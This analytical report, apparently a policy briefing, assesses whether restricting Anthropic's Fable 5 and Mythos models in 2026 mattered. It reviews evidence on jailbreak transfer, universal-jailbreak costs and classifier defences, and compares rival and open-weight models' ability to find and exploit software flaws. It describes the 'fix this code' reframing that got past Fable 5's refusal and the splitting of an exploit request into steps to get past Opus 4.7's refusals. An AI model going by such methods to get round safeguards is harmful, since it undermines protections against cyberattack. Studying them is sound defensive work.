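| Claude Opus 4.5 | (same model) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | over 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | over 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Even the 2.5% figure slightly overstates transfer, because it includes attacks that contestants had built against Opus 4.5 itself. About 67 attacks succeeded in total. The collection included 44 built against Opus 4.5, and at least half of those worked again, so attacks built against other models succeeded less than 2% of the time.

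Some of the asymmetry in the table arises because some models are easier to jailbreak than others. The contestants could also adapt a trick that worked on one model to the next, which inflates the measured transfer.

A bigger caveat is that the second contest tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that a model reads while working for someone else. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. The 2025 contest allowed both, and hidden instructions succeeded 27.1% of the time, against 5.7% for attacks typed into the chat. The contests are therefore better evidence about which way attacks transfer between models than about how often a jailbreak that bypasses safeguards against hacking would transfer. The models they tested are also out of date. Gray Swan had held further rounds up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*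 (2026).

### Why jailbreaks transfer

One explanation for transfer is that separately trained models come to represent text internally in similar ways, so an input that makes one fail also makes another fail. Angell and colleagues tested this on 20 open-weight models from three families, using 10,329 jailbreak prompts and ten answers to each. To compare two models, they took 10,000 harmless prompts and found, for each prompt, the 100 others that each model represented most similarly. Their similarity score is the number of pairings found in both models divided by the number found in either. Jailbreaks that worked strongly on one model were more likely to work on another, and no pair of very similar models showed weak transfer. Some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer, so similarity can't fully explain it.

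In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) studied how strings of the kind Zou's program produced affect the internal activity of four small models. They subtracted a model's average activity on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones to get a "refusal direction". Moving the activity along this direction makes the model more likely to refuse. The strings that pushed the activity furthest the opposite way transferred best. The similarity between the new request and the one the string was made for mattered much less.

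The best causal evidence comes from distillation experiments. Angell and colleagues trained a student model on a teacher model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, using three pairs of models. In one pair, the similarity score rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three, jailbreaks that worked on the student became more likely to work on the teacher, although the student had never seen the teacher answer a harmful request. If Anthropic is right that Chinese laboratories have trained models on Claude's answers, those models may share more of Claude's weaknesses than they otherwise would, but this inference is based on much smaller models.

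The evidence that similar training data makes models vulnerable to the same jailbreaks is surprisingly weak. Chang and colleagues built 150 small models from 25 collections of training text, gave them all the same safety training, and compared which of 3,212 jailbreak prompts worked on each one. They measured the similarity between models as a correlation, where 1 would mean that two models had exactly the same pattern of weaknesses.

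- Two models built on the same initial training run, with the safety examples in a different order, had a correlation of 0.984.
- Two models from separate training runs on the same text had a correlation of 0.811.
- Two models trained on different text had a correlation of 0.779.

Repeating the training on identical text changed the pattern much more than switching to different text did. The best of 91 jailbreak templates for one model was still the best for a model from a new training run only 27% of the time. But a correlation of 0.779 is still high. Shared training methods may account for some of it, as may differences in how strong the prompts are. The largest models had a billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), which is tiny by commercial standards.

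The last explanation is that developers train every assistant both to follow instructions and to refuse some of them, and a jailbreak exploits the conflict between these aims. Dziemian and colleagues found one group of nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models, and suspected a weakness in how developers train models to follow instructions. This is plausible, but similar internal representations could produce the same result, and the researchers did not vary the training to test which explanation was right.

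### Classifiers and other limits

These explanations all concern the model itself, but a hosted model usually has classifiers too, and each provider builds its own. A jailbreak then has to get the model to comply without triggering the classifiers, and one that gets past Anthropic's classifiers may not get past OpenAI's.

The best recent comparison is *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI. It assembled 1,500 attacks from known techniques, 1,000 at random and 500 chosen by an expert, and tried them on the main models of four companies. It counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and hacking. The costs below are the paper's estimates of what an attacker would spend to find one universal jailbreak by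 random search.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost to find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

More than three quarters of the expert's attacks were universal on Grok 4.5, but none were universal on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. This fits the view that layered safeguards stop transfer, though the researchers couldn't tell which layer had stopped an attack because they saw only the final answers. Fable 5's new classifier, which was in place by the mid-July test, probably doesn't explain the result, because the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had no universal jailbreaks either.

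The test has important gaps. It left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which Timm and colleagues say can be particularly effective against the most robust models. Their automated judge missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks in a hand-checked sample, though it wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the failures. They also screened each attack on a few requests and dropped those that did poorly, so they could have missed attacks that work for only one behaviour. The hacking requests covered topics such as malware, stolen credentials and network intrusion, so they tested something different from Amazon's technique for finding flaws in code.

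Providers also limit transfer by blocking jailbreaks once they become public. Timm and colleagues rewrote most of the techniques they collected because they expected providers to have patched the exact wording. The underlying idea can still work on other models in a new form. A patch protects only the models of the provider that makes it, so the classifier Anthropic trained to stop Amazon's technique did not make other companies' models safer.

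Jailbreaks found on small open-weight models sometimes work on leading commercial ones. A September 2026 CyberScoop podcast, *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, describes examples from a guest's team but gives no rate of transfer.

### How hard are universal jailbreaks to find?

By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, though finding one took far longer on some systems than on others. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the forbidden answers these jailbreaks extracted were about as accurate as those from a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

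AISI compared two leading models released six months apart, using requests about biological weapons. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first with a publicly known technique. Breaking the second took over seven hours and a new technique, or about 40 times as much effort. A comparison of two models in one of the best-defended fields doesn't establish a steady trend. AISI saw similar progress in some other systems, and attributed it to companies adding layers of safeguards and fixing universal jailbreaks quickly.

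Progress was much slower elsewhere. AISI often found it far easier to jailbreak a model on topics other than biology, so the seven-hour figure may not apply to hacking. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that a universal jailbreak for hacking requests on Grok 4.5 cost $24 in FAR.AI's test. Open-weight models also remained quick to jailbreak.

More capable models are not automatically harder to jailbreak. Using data from the 2025 competition, AISI found that differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. It concluded that robustness depends mostly on how much work a company puts into its safeguards. Anthropic says it doubled the number of staff working on safeguards in the month before it launched Fable 5.

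Seven hours of expert work would deter many amateurs but hardly a foreign military intelligence service, the user Lutnick warned about in his June letter.

### Are the leading models becoming more alike?

Models seem to be becoming less alike in how well they resist jailbreaks. F5 Labs (2026), the research arm of a security vendor, reported in July that the latest flagship models were converging in capability but not in security. Their average performance clustered between about 38% and 53%, but their scores on the company's own security index ranged from 16 for Grok 4.3 to 93 for Claude Sonnet 5. Models also differed widely in FAR.AI's results, where the two most resistant cost more than 200 times as much to break as the least resistant.

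Not all of the weaker models are catching up. Of the attacks that Dziemian and colleagues replayed, 16% succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, so Google had made progress on prompt injection. But while Timm and colleagues found universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for the newer Grok 4.5, they found at least as many for Grok 4.5 in every other field. Repeating the same test on all the leading models over several years would give better evidence of a trend, but nobody has done this.

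The critics of the Fable 5 control are probably right that a narrow jailbreak that works on Fable 5 will often work on a less guarded model. Most successful attacks in the 2025 competition were tailored to one model and one task, but those that beat robust models still tended to work on other models. Sometimes the attacker won't need a jailbreak on the less guarded model, as Anthropic argued about the flaws in Amazon's report.

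AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested by late 2025, but one search might cost $58 while another might cost $14,000 and find nothing. A universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 is therefore poor evidence that one exists for Fable 5. If somebody found one for Fable 5, the competition results suggest that it could work on many weaker models too, though no one has tested this directly. An attacker who loses access to Fable 5 doesn't need to wait for that discovery, because he can already jailbreak some of its competitors cheaply, though they may not be good enough at hacking.

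## Can other models do the same work without a jailbreak?

Other models can do what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do, apparently without a jailbreak. In June 2026 many models could find a simple flaw in code that a user gave them. Far fewer could turn a flaw into a working attack or break into a whole network, and Mythos was better at these tasks than almost any rival. By December an open-weight Chinese model had matched Mythos 5 on several tests, and newer OpenAI models had probably overtaken it.

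### The test behind the directive

Katie Moussouris has given the fullest public description of Amazon's test. Anthropic had shared the researchers' paper with her privately, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. According to her post for Luta Security, the researchers took open-source code with publicly known flaws and added new code with planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to "review the code for security issues", and Fable 5 refused. When they then asked the models to "fix this code", Fable 5 complied, and the researchers took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

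Kahn (2026) pointed out in *‘Fix this code’* that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use a repair request to locate flaws. A test script checks a repair by sending the program the input that used to break it, so running the script on an unrepaired copy demonstrates the flaw. This may explain why Moussouris described the output as patch tests, while Anthropic said that Fable 5 had in one case written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

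Turning such a script into a usable attack usually takes much more work. Making a program crash is much easier than taking control of it, and modern systems have defenses that an attacker must also get around.

Moussouris concluded that the prompts worked because they were ordinary defensive requests. She thought Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that trying would make the model worse at repairing software. She was partly right, since Anthropic's new classifier blocks the technique but raises more false alarms.

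### Anthropic's comparison of models

Besides checking that weaker models could find the same flaws, Anthropic asked them for the single exploit demonstration. This was easier still. Every model the company tested could reproduce it, including:

- Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8
- OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5
- Moonshot's Kimi K2.7

Haiku is Anthropic's smallest and cheapest line of models, so if this result is accurate, the demonstration required very little skill.

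Anthropic wanted to show that the jailbreak was minor, and it did not publish its prompts, the number of attempts or the success rates. Some of the flaws were already public, so the models may have learned about them in training. The researchers also gave the models the relevant code instead of having them search for it.

The comparison suggests that Amazon's technique gave attackers nothing new. But because every model passed the test, it can't show how much the models differ on harder work.

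About 100 security professionals had made a similar claim in an open letter by 15 June. According to Kahn, they wrote that GPT-5.5, recent Claude models and Kimi could all review code in much the same way, and that Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding flaws or at weaponising them. Most of them had not read Amazon's paper, so they were relying on their experience with these models. The evidence supports their claim about finding flaws, but gives much less support to their claim about weaponising them.

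### Small models and Mythos's discoveries

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the April model, it described several old flaws the model had found. Two of them became popular tests for other models.

The first was a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. One function copied a login credential from the network into a space with 96 bytes left, without checking the credential's length. An attacker who sent a longer credential could overwrite nearby memory and take over the machine. The second was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. Finding it requires noticing that certain very large numbers wrap around and make a comparison give the wrong result.

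For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort gave the faulty FreeBSD function to eight small or cheap models, and all eight found the flaw. On the OpenBSD code, only one of the eight worked out the whole problem, and another called the code "robust". Fort had a commercial reason to play down Mythos, because he founded AISLE, a company with its own AI system for finding flaws.

*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticized the test because the models had a lot of help. Fort had picked out the right function and told them that the length came from the network, which is a strong hint.

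A reader suggested also testing the models on the repaired function. Fort gave six models both versions, three times each. All six found the flaw in the faulty version every time, but only one consistently recognised that the repaired version was safe, and three reported a flaw in it on every run. A model that calls all code vulnerable would also have scored full marks on the original test.

In *System Over Model*, Fort gave the models much less help. He wrote a simple scanner that has a model describe each file, look for common types of flaw, and then review its own findings several times. When given the whole 1,653-line FreeBSD file, each of the six models tested found the flaw in one to three of its three runs.

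Fort then scanned about 35,000 FreeBSD files with one of OpenAI's cheapest models, which produced hundreds of findings. He reviewed the 30 to 40 most promising with the help of coding assistants. Several were real, including two bugs in the same part of the system as the bug Mythos found. FreeBSD's maintainer had confirmed one of them when Fort published. Model usage for all of the work, including a scan of OpenBSD, cost less than $100.

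In *System Over Model, Tested*, the independent researcher clearbluejar got messier results with the same scanner, using two open-weight models that fit on a single consumer graphics card to scan about 50 FreeBSD files. Neither model's final list included the famous flaw. One of them, Gemma, reported a length check that the code doesn't contain.

When clearbluejar repeated the scan of the faulty file, Gemma found the flaw in all 17 further runs, so the first miss was bad luck. False alarms were a bigger problem. Of the 30 findings on Gemma's original list, only one was a real defect, and it was not the flaw Gemma had first missed. An extra step that checked whether an attacker could reach each reported flaw cut the list to five.

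The most convincing replication is by Niels Provos, who added the faulty OpenBSD code in 1998. *Finding zero days with any model* (APNIC, 2026) describes his system, which directs several AI agents and keeps a written log of the investigation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the OpenBSD flaw but could not prove it. Claude Opus 4.6 then reproduced the crash with some manual steering from Provos, who already knew the answer.

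Provos then used the system with GLM 5.1, an open-weight Chinese model, to examine another widely used piece of software. Without manual steering, the system found an 18-year-old flaw that nobody had reported, so nobody could have hinted at the answer. An investigation cost about $30 with Sonnet or GLM and $150 with Opus.

By mid-2026, finding old flaws in large programs did not require Mythos, though cheaper models needed a good system around them and more human checking. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published by the research organisation Epoch AI the day before the June directive, reached a similar view. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations had recorded. The total was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, after Mythos Preview came out. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free usage, so the increase may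 be due to more searching rather than a more capable model.

The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one more minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thought Mythos's main advantages in this work were fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws were serious. These advantages save experts a lot of time, but a patient attacker could manage without them.

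### Turning a flaw into an attack

Mythos had a much clearer lead in building exploits. Anthropic described one that combined four browser flaws and broke out of two layers of protection. For the FreeBSD flaw, Mythos needed to deliver more than 1,000 bytes of instructions but could send only about 304 at a time, so it split them across 15 network requests.

Fort described this limit to the small models and asked for ways around it. None of their answers involved splitting the attack up. Some included other approaches, such as a shorter set of instructions, but he did not test whether they worked.

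Provos also had trouble getting an exploit for the 18-year-old flaw, because Claude Opus 4.7 refused to write one. When he divided the job into seven smaller steps, the model completed two before refusing again. A model that finds flaws without a jailbreak may therefore still need one to exploit them.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure exploit building, into a single index. It estimated that Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the trend in AI progress (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap slightly, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but Epoch AI judged Mythos Preview to be much better than GPT-5.5 at building exploits.

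In a joint American and British test in July, Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model than the one in Anthropic's comparison, scored far below leading American models. CAISI (2026) used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The model receives a description of each flaw and earns credit for every stage it reaches, the last of which is running arbitrary code on the target. Kimi K3 never reached that stage, while the best American models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports an overall score of 32.2% for Kimi K3 and an average of 76.2% for the American models, which the testers did not name.

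The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full ability. A member of the public would have needed a jailbreak to get the same help. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits, so an attacker could use it without a jailbreak but would get much weaker help.

### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI ran two kinds of tests on Mythos Preview. In capture-the-flag tasks, a model breaks into a small target and retrieves hidden text. In a cyber range, it attacks a simulated company network, starting with a foothold inside it.

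AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model could complete any of them before April 2025. GPT-5.5 was at least as good at this kind of task, and Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 outperformed Mythos on a range of them.

AISI's tasks had become too easy to separate Mythos Preview from GPT-5.5. Six of the tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI lifted a limit on how much text it could process, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

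The cyber ranges showed the differences between models more clearly. The Last Ones is a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial site and was harder for the models AISI tested to complete. The table shows how often each model finished the whole attack.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
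| Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 | none |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | none |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | none | none |

AISI first reported that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts on The Last Ones, and later reported 3. With either figure, GPT-5.5 looked nearly equal to Mythos Preview in early May, because AISI had tested only an early version of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic's Glasswing partners received a stronger version, so the early comparison understated the gap between the two models.

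Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10, and from about 26% to 88% for 6 in 10. If two models were equally good, a difference as large as 6 against 3 would still occur by chance more than a third of the time. The Last Ones, Cooling Tower and the exploit benchmarks together provide stronger evidence of Mythos's lead over GPT-5.5 than The Last Ones alone.

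The average number of steps completed is a finer measure than the number of complete attacks. The early Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16. In July, according to CAISI, Kimi K3 averaged 17 and the best American models averaged 28.5. GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model at hacking in June, averaged 11.

Cody, a critic of the June control, cited GPT-5.5's result on The Last Ones as evidence that the same broad capability had remained available. He had a point, because both models could sometimes complete an attack that no model had completed before April. But GPT-5.5 completed the attack less often than the newer Mythos Preview and never finished Cooling Tower, so anyone switching to it would have lost some capability.

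These ranges had no defenders, and the models weren't penalized for setting off alarms, so success on them doesn't mean that a model can break into a well-run company.

The Mythos results in the table are for Mythos Preview, while the June letter restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. On CyScenarioBench, a set of similar multi-step attacks from the security company Irregular, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of its runs, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Opus 4.8 16.6%. Opus 4.8, which takes over the requests that Fable 5's classifiers block, completed these longer attacks less than half as often as Mythos 5.

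### The models of late 2026

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new ranges with stronger security than the earlier ones. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. AISI found it about as good as Mythos 5 on all three ranges, making it the first open-weight model to reach that level. According to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), Moonshot had said that it removed hacking data before releasing the weights. If so, the model remained very capable without that data.

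Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. This was presumably Zero Energy, which AISI built over five months with the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no deliberate route for the attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model in July, never solved it.

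*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Twelve successes in 12 runs is much firmer evidence than 6 in 10, since the 95% confidence interval for the success rate starts at about 74%.

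The simulation still had no defenders, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the model's safeguards, so an ordinary user would probably need a jailbreak to get the same help. But a user can download Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights and remove whatever safeguards it has.

### Which tasks overlapped?

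In June, other models could do nearly all the work in Amazon's report, which was to find simple flaws in a given piece of code and demonstrate one of them. Kimi K2.7 could do both, and US export controls could not restrict access to it. Other models could also do much of the work of searching large programs for unknown flaws, although people using cheaper models had to build a better system and sort through more false alarms.

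Other models were well behind Mythos at building full exploits and carrying out long attacks on networks. The closest was GPT-5.5, an American model, and no Chinese model was close at the time. When Fable 5 went offline, a foreign attacker who knew only Amazon's trick lost almost nothing. An attacker with a universal jailbreak would have lost a capability that no foreign model offered, but Anthropic knew of no such jailbreak. By December, that attacker could have gotten roughly the same capability by downloading Kimi K3.1 Pro.

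## How quickly can users switch to foreign and open-weight models?

A user who loses access to an American model can switch to a Chinese one within minutes, but it will usually be weaker. In June 2026 the best open-weight model was China's GLM-5.2, which matched American models released roughly three to seven months earlier. By the autumn, newer Chinese models matched the April and June versions of Mythos on some hacking tests. There is little evidence that the Fable 5 shutdown drove many people to foreign models.

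### How evaluators calculate the lag

Evaluators estimate how far behind a model is by finding an older leading model that performs about as well and counting the months between the two releases. Choosing the older model is the hard part because models do well on different tests.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that works out each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the same exam results. Here the students are AI models. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability

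1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, it has a 50% chance of solving the task. CAISI finds the ability and difficulty values that best fit all the results and puts them on a scale where a 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. If a leading model solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), a model 400 points lower has odds of 1 to 10 and solves it about 9% of the time.

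GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about the same on hacking as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February, and CAISI dates GLM-5.2's release to 16 June, so the lag was a little over four months. Across all subjects, GLM-5.2 was similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December, a lag of six months.

These figures are less precise than they look, because a small change in a model's score can change the estimated lag by months. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses an index of general ability from the research organisation Epoch AI. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and the successor it released three months later are only about three points apart on that index, while the confidence interval for one open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, spans almost 11 points. The four-month figure is steadier than an estimate for any single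 model because it is an average over several.

### How far behind are the best open-weight models?

Two models released in spring and early summer 2026 show how much the answer depends on the test. The table combines results from CAISI, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, and yaroslavvb's online tracker in *How far behind is open-source AI*. The tracker uses a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

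| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (yaroslavvb) | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
| General ability (CAISI) | about 8 months | about 6 months |
| Separate hacking tasks (UK AISI) | 5 months | 4 months |
| Attacks on simulated networks (UK AISI) | over 7 months | just under 7 months |

One reason for the spread is that developers can train on the questions in public tests, or on similar ones, so scores on those tests can overstate a model's ability. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Similarly, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but on CAISI's own private programming test, the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

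Both models were further behind on long network attacks than on short hacking exercises. UK AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests and because a model may stall from poor long-term planning rather than a lack of hacking skill, though an attacker would be stuck in either case.

Open-weight models' lag behind closed models in hacking shrank between 2025 and mid-2026. UK AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and 4 to 7 months for the two models in the table. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) gives the latest estimate, from October, based on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August. It uses Epoch AI's hacking index rather than UK AISI's tests, so its figure doesn't necessarily mean that the gap has widened.

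Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag behind the leading models in general ability at around three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. A Mozilla study also found a four-month lag, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. These estimates predate Claude Fable 5.2, which set a new record on Epoch AI's index in November, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind, partly because of American chip controls and a crackdown on distillation.

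### How long did it take to catch up with Mythos?

Each of these lags is the age of the American model that a Chinese model has just matched. They don't show how long a restricted model will stay ahead, which is what a government considering a control wants to know. UK AISI cautioned that its figures could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

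Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 matched at least part of Mythos Preview's hacking ability within about five months. In late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview could. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and had an interest in showing that its caution in April was justified. But CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking, and Epoch AI independently showed that the model's exploits could work on important software. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly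 $1,000 each.

The second case is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 on three of AISI's simulated networks. Mythos 5 came out in June, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, again about five months later.

Two cases are weak evidence, and a model that matches another on some tests can't necessarily replace it. GLM-5.3 also seems to rank lower on Lee and Barry's broader index than in Anthropic's comparison. If Lee and Barry counted back from its August release, their index puts it level with the American models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview existed. Still, five months is a reasonable guess at how long a control on one of these models could have kept the ability to build exploits away from people who rely on open weights. The June control ended after 18 days, well within that period.

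### What does a user have to do to switch?

A programmer who reaches a model over the internet can often switch to another by changing a few lines of code. Chinese companies sell hosted access to their own models, and because the weights are public, hosting companies elsewhere can offer them too.

Running a private copy takes more effort. GLM-5.2 has about 700 billion parameters, and CAISI ran a version that stores each one in one byte, so the weights alone fill about 700 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200, one of the chips CAISI used, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a copy needs at least five. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would need about 20 at the same precision. A company or an intelligence service can afford to buy or rent that many, but most individuals would have to use a host.

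Switching also tends to save money. UK AISI estimated that a long attack on a simulated network cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. The cheaper models did not get as far as Opus 4.6, but an attacker can afford many more attempts with them.

Safeguards are a small obstacle to switching. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests in a CAISI test of openly malicious questions, even when CAISI used a public jailbreak. But it never refused on ten exploit-building tasks with no stated malicious purpose. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Removing the refusals from a downloaded copy costs a few thousand dollars in computing, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026).

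### Did people switch while Fable 5 was off?

No figures appear to have been published on where Fable 5's users went between 12 and 30 June. Moussouris wrote afterwards, in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, that adversaries "kept right at it with GPT-5.5 and other highly capable models". This is plausible, since GPT-5.5 was available throughout, but she gave no data. If she is right, these adversaries mostly moved to another American model. Foreign users did not need a Chinese one, because the letter to Anthropic covered only its two newest models.

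Commentators who say that users are leaving American models often cite OpenRouter, a service that lets developers reach many companies' models through one account. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that Chinese open-weight models' share of OpenRouter traffic rose from under 2% in late 2024 to about 61% by 2026, though the 2026 figure counts only the most popular models.

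Most of that large rise must have happened before the ban. OpenRouter's customers are also a poor sample of AI users. The sample leaves out people who use the ChatGPT or Claude apps, companies that buy directly from a developer, and anyone who runs a downloaded model. OpenRouter's customers chose a service designed for switching, so they probably move between models more readily than most users.

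The 61% is a share of the text that the top models process, not of users or spending. If those models handled half of all traffic, the 61% would be about 30% of the total. Cheap models also attract bulk work. At UK AISI's prices for network attacks, if DeepSeek V4 Pro handled 61% of the text and Claude Opus the rest, DeepSeek would receive only about 2% of the spending.

Download counts have a similar weakness. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* reports that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, but notes that downloads do not translate directly into products or business use. Better models also don't always get more downloads. Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI tested in late 2025, was an advance on earlier open-weight models, but it had a tenth as many downloads in its first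 month as DeepSeek R1 did in its first month.

Many American companies nonetheless use Chinese models. The House committee and its partner in the investigation, the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, took documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They concluded that Chinese open-weight models were widely used across the economy because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leading models. The investigation began in April, two months before the ban, so companies already had reasons to switch that were unrelated to export controls. The committees also found much of this use hard to track, because a company can download a model, adapt it and rename it.

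Attackers use open-weight models too. The committees cite public reports of break-ins at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese AI penetration-testing tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The case shows that an attacker can do serious damage without the best model, though nobody has suggested that this attacker would otherwise have used Fable 5.

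### Were new foreign models a response to the ban?

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that three models were answers to the Fable 5 ban:

- GLM-5.2, which they say Z.ai released on 13 June, a day after Lutnick's letter. Z.ai promoted it as a model without borders that any company could download.
- A model from Rio de Janeiro's city government, which came out a day after that and builds on Alibaba's Qwen.
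- Fugu Ultra, from the Japanese company Sakana, which promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

Any of the three models that appeared within days cannot have been started as a response, because training and testing a model takes much longer. Z.ai was also on its usual schedule. It had released a new GLM version every seven to twelve weeks since September 2025, and GLM-5.2 came about ten weeks after GLM-5.1. Rio needed less time because it adapted a finished model, but two days would still be very little time for a city government to decide on a model, train it and publish it.

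The companies could, however, change their marketing overnight, and Sakana's slogan clearly refers to export controls. They might also have released a model a few days early. Graylin and Rosenwasser are therefore right that the ban gave foreign suppliers a selling point, though it did not lead them to develop the models they were selling.

It is harder to find governments or companies that have moved away from American models because of the June ban. There were the calls for independence in France and Britain, and the American defense contractor Palantir published a post urging customers around the world to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate". Graylin and Rosenwasser mention national AI projects in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates that build on Qwen, but they don't show that the ban led to either choice.

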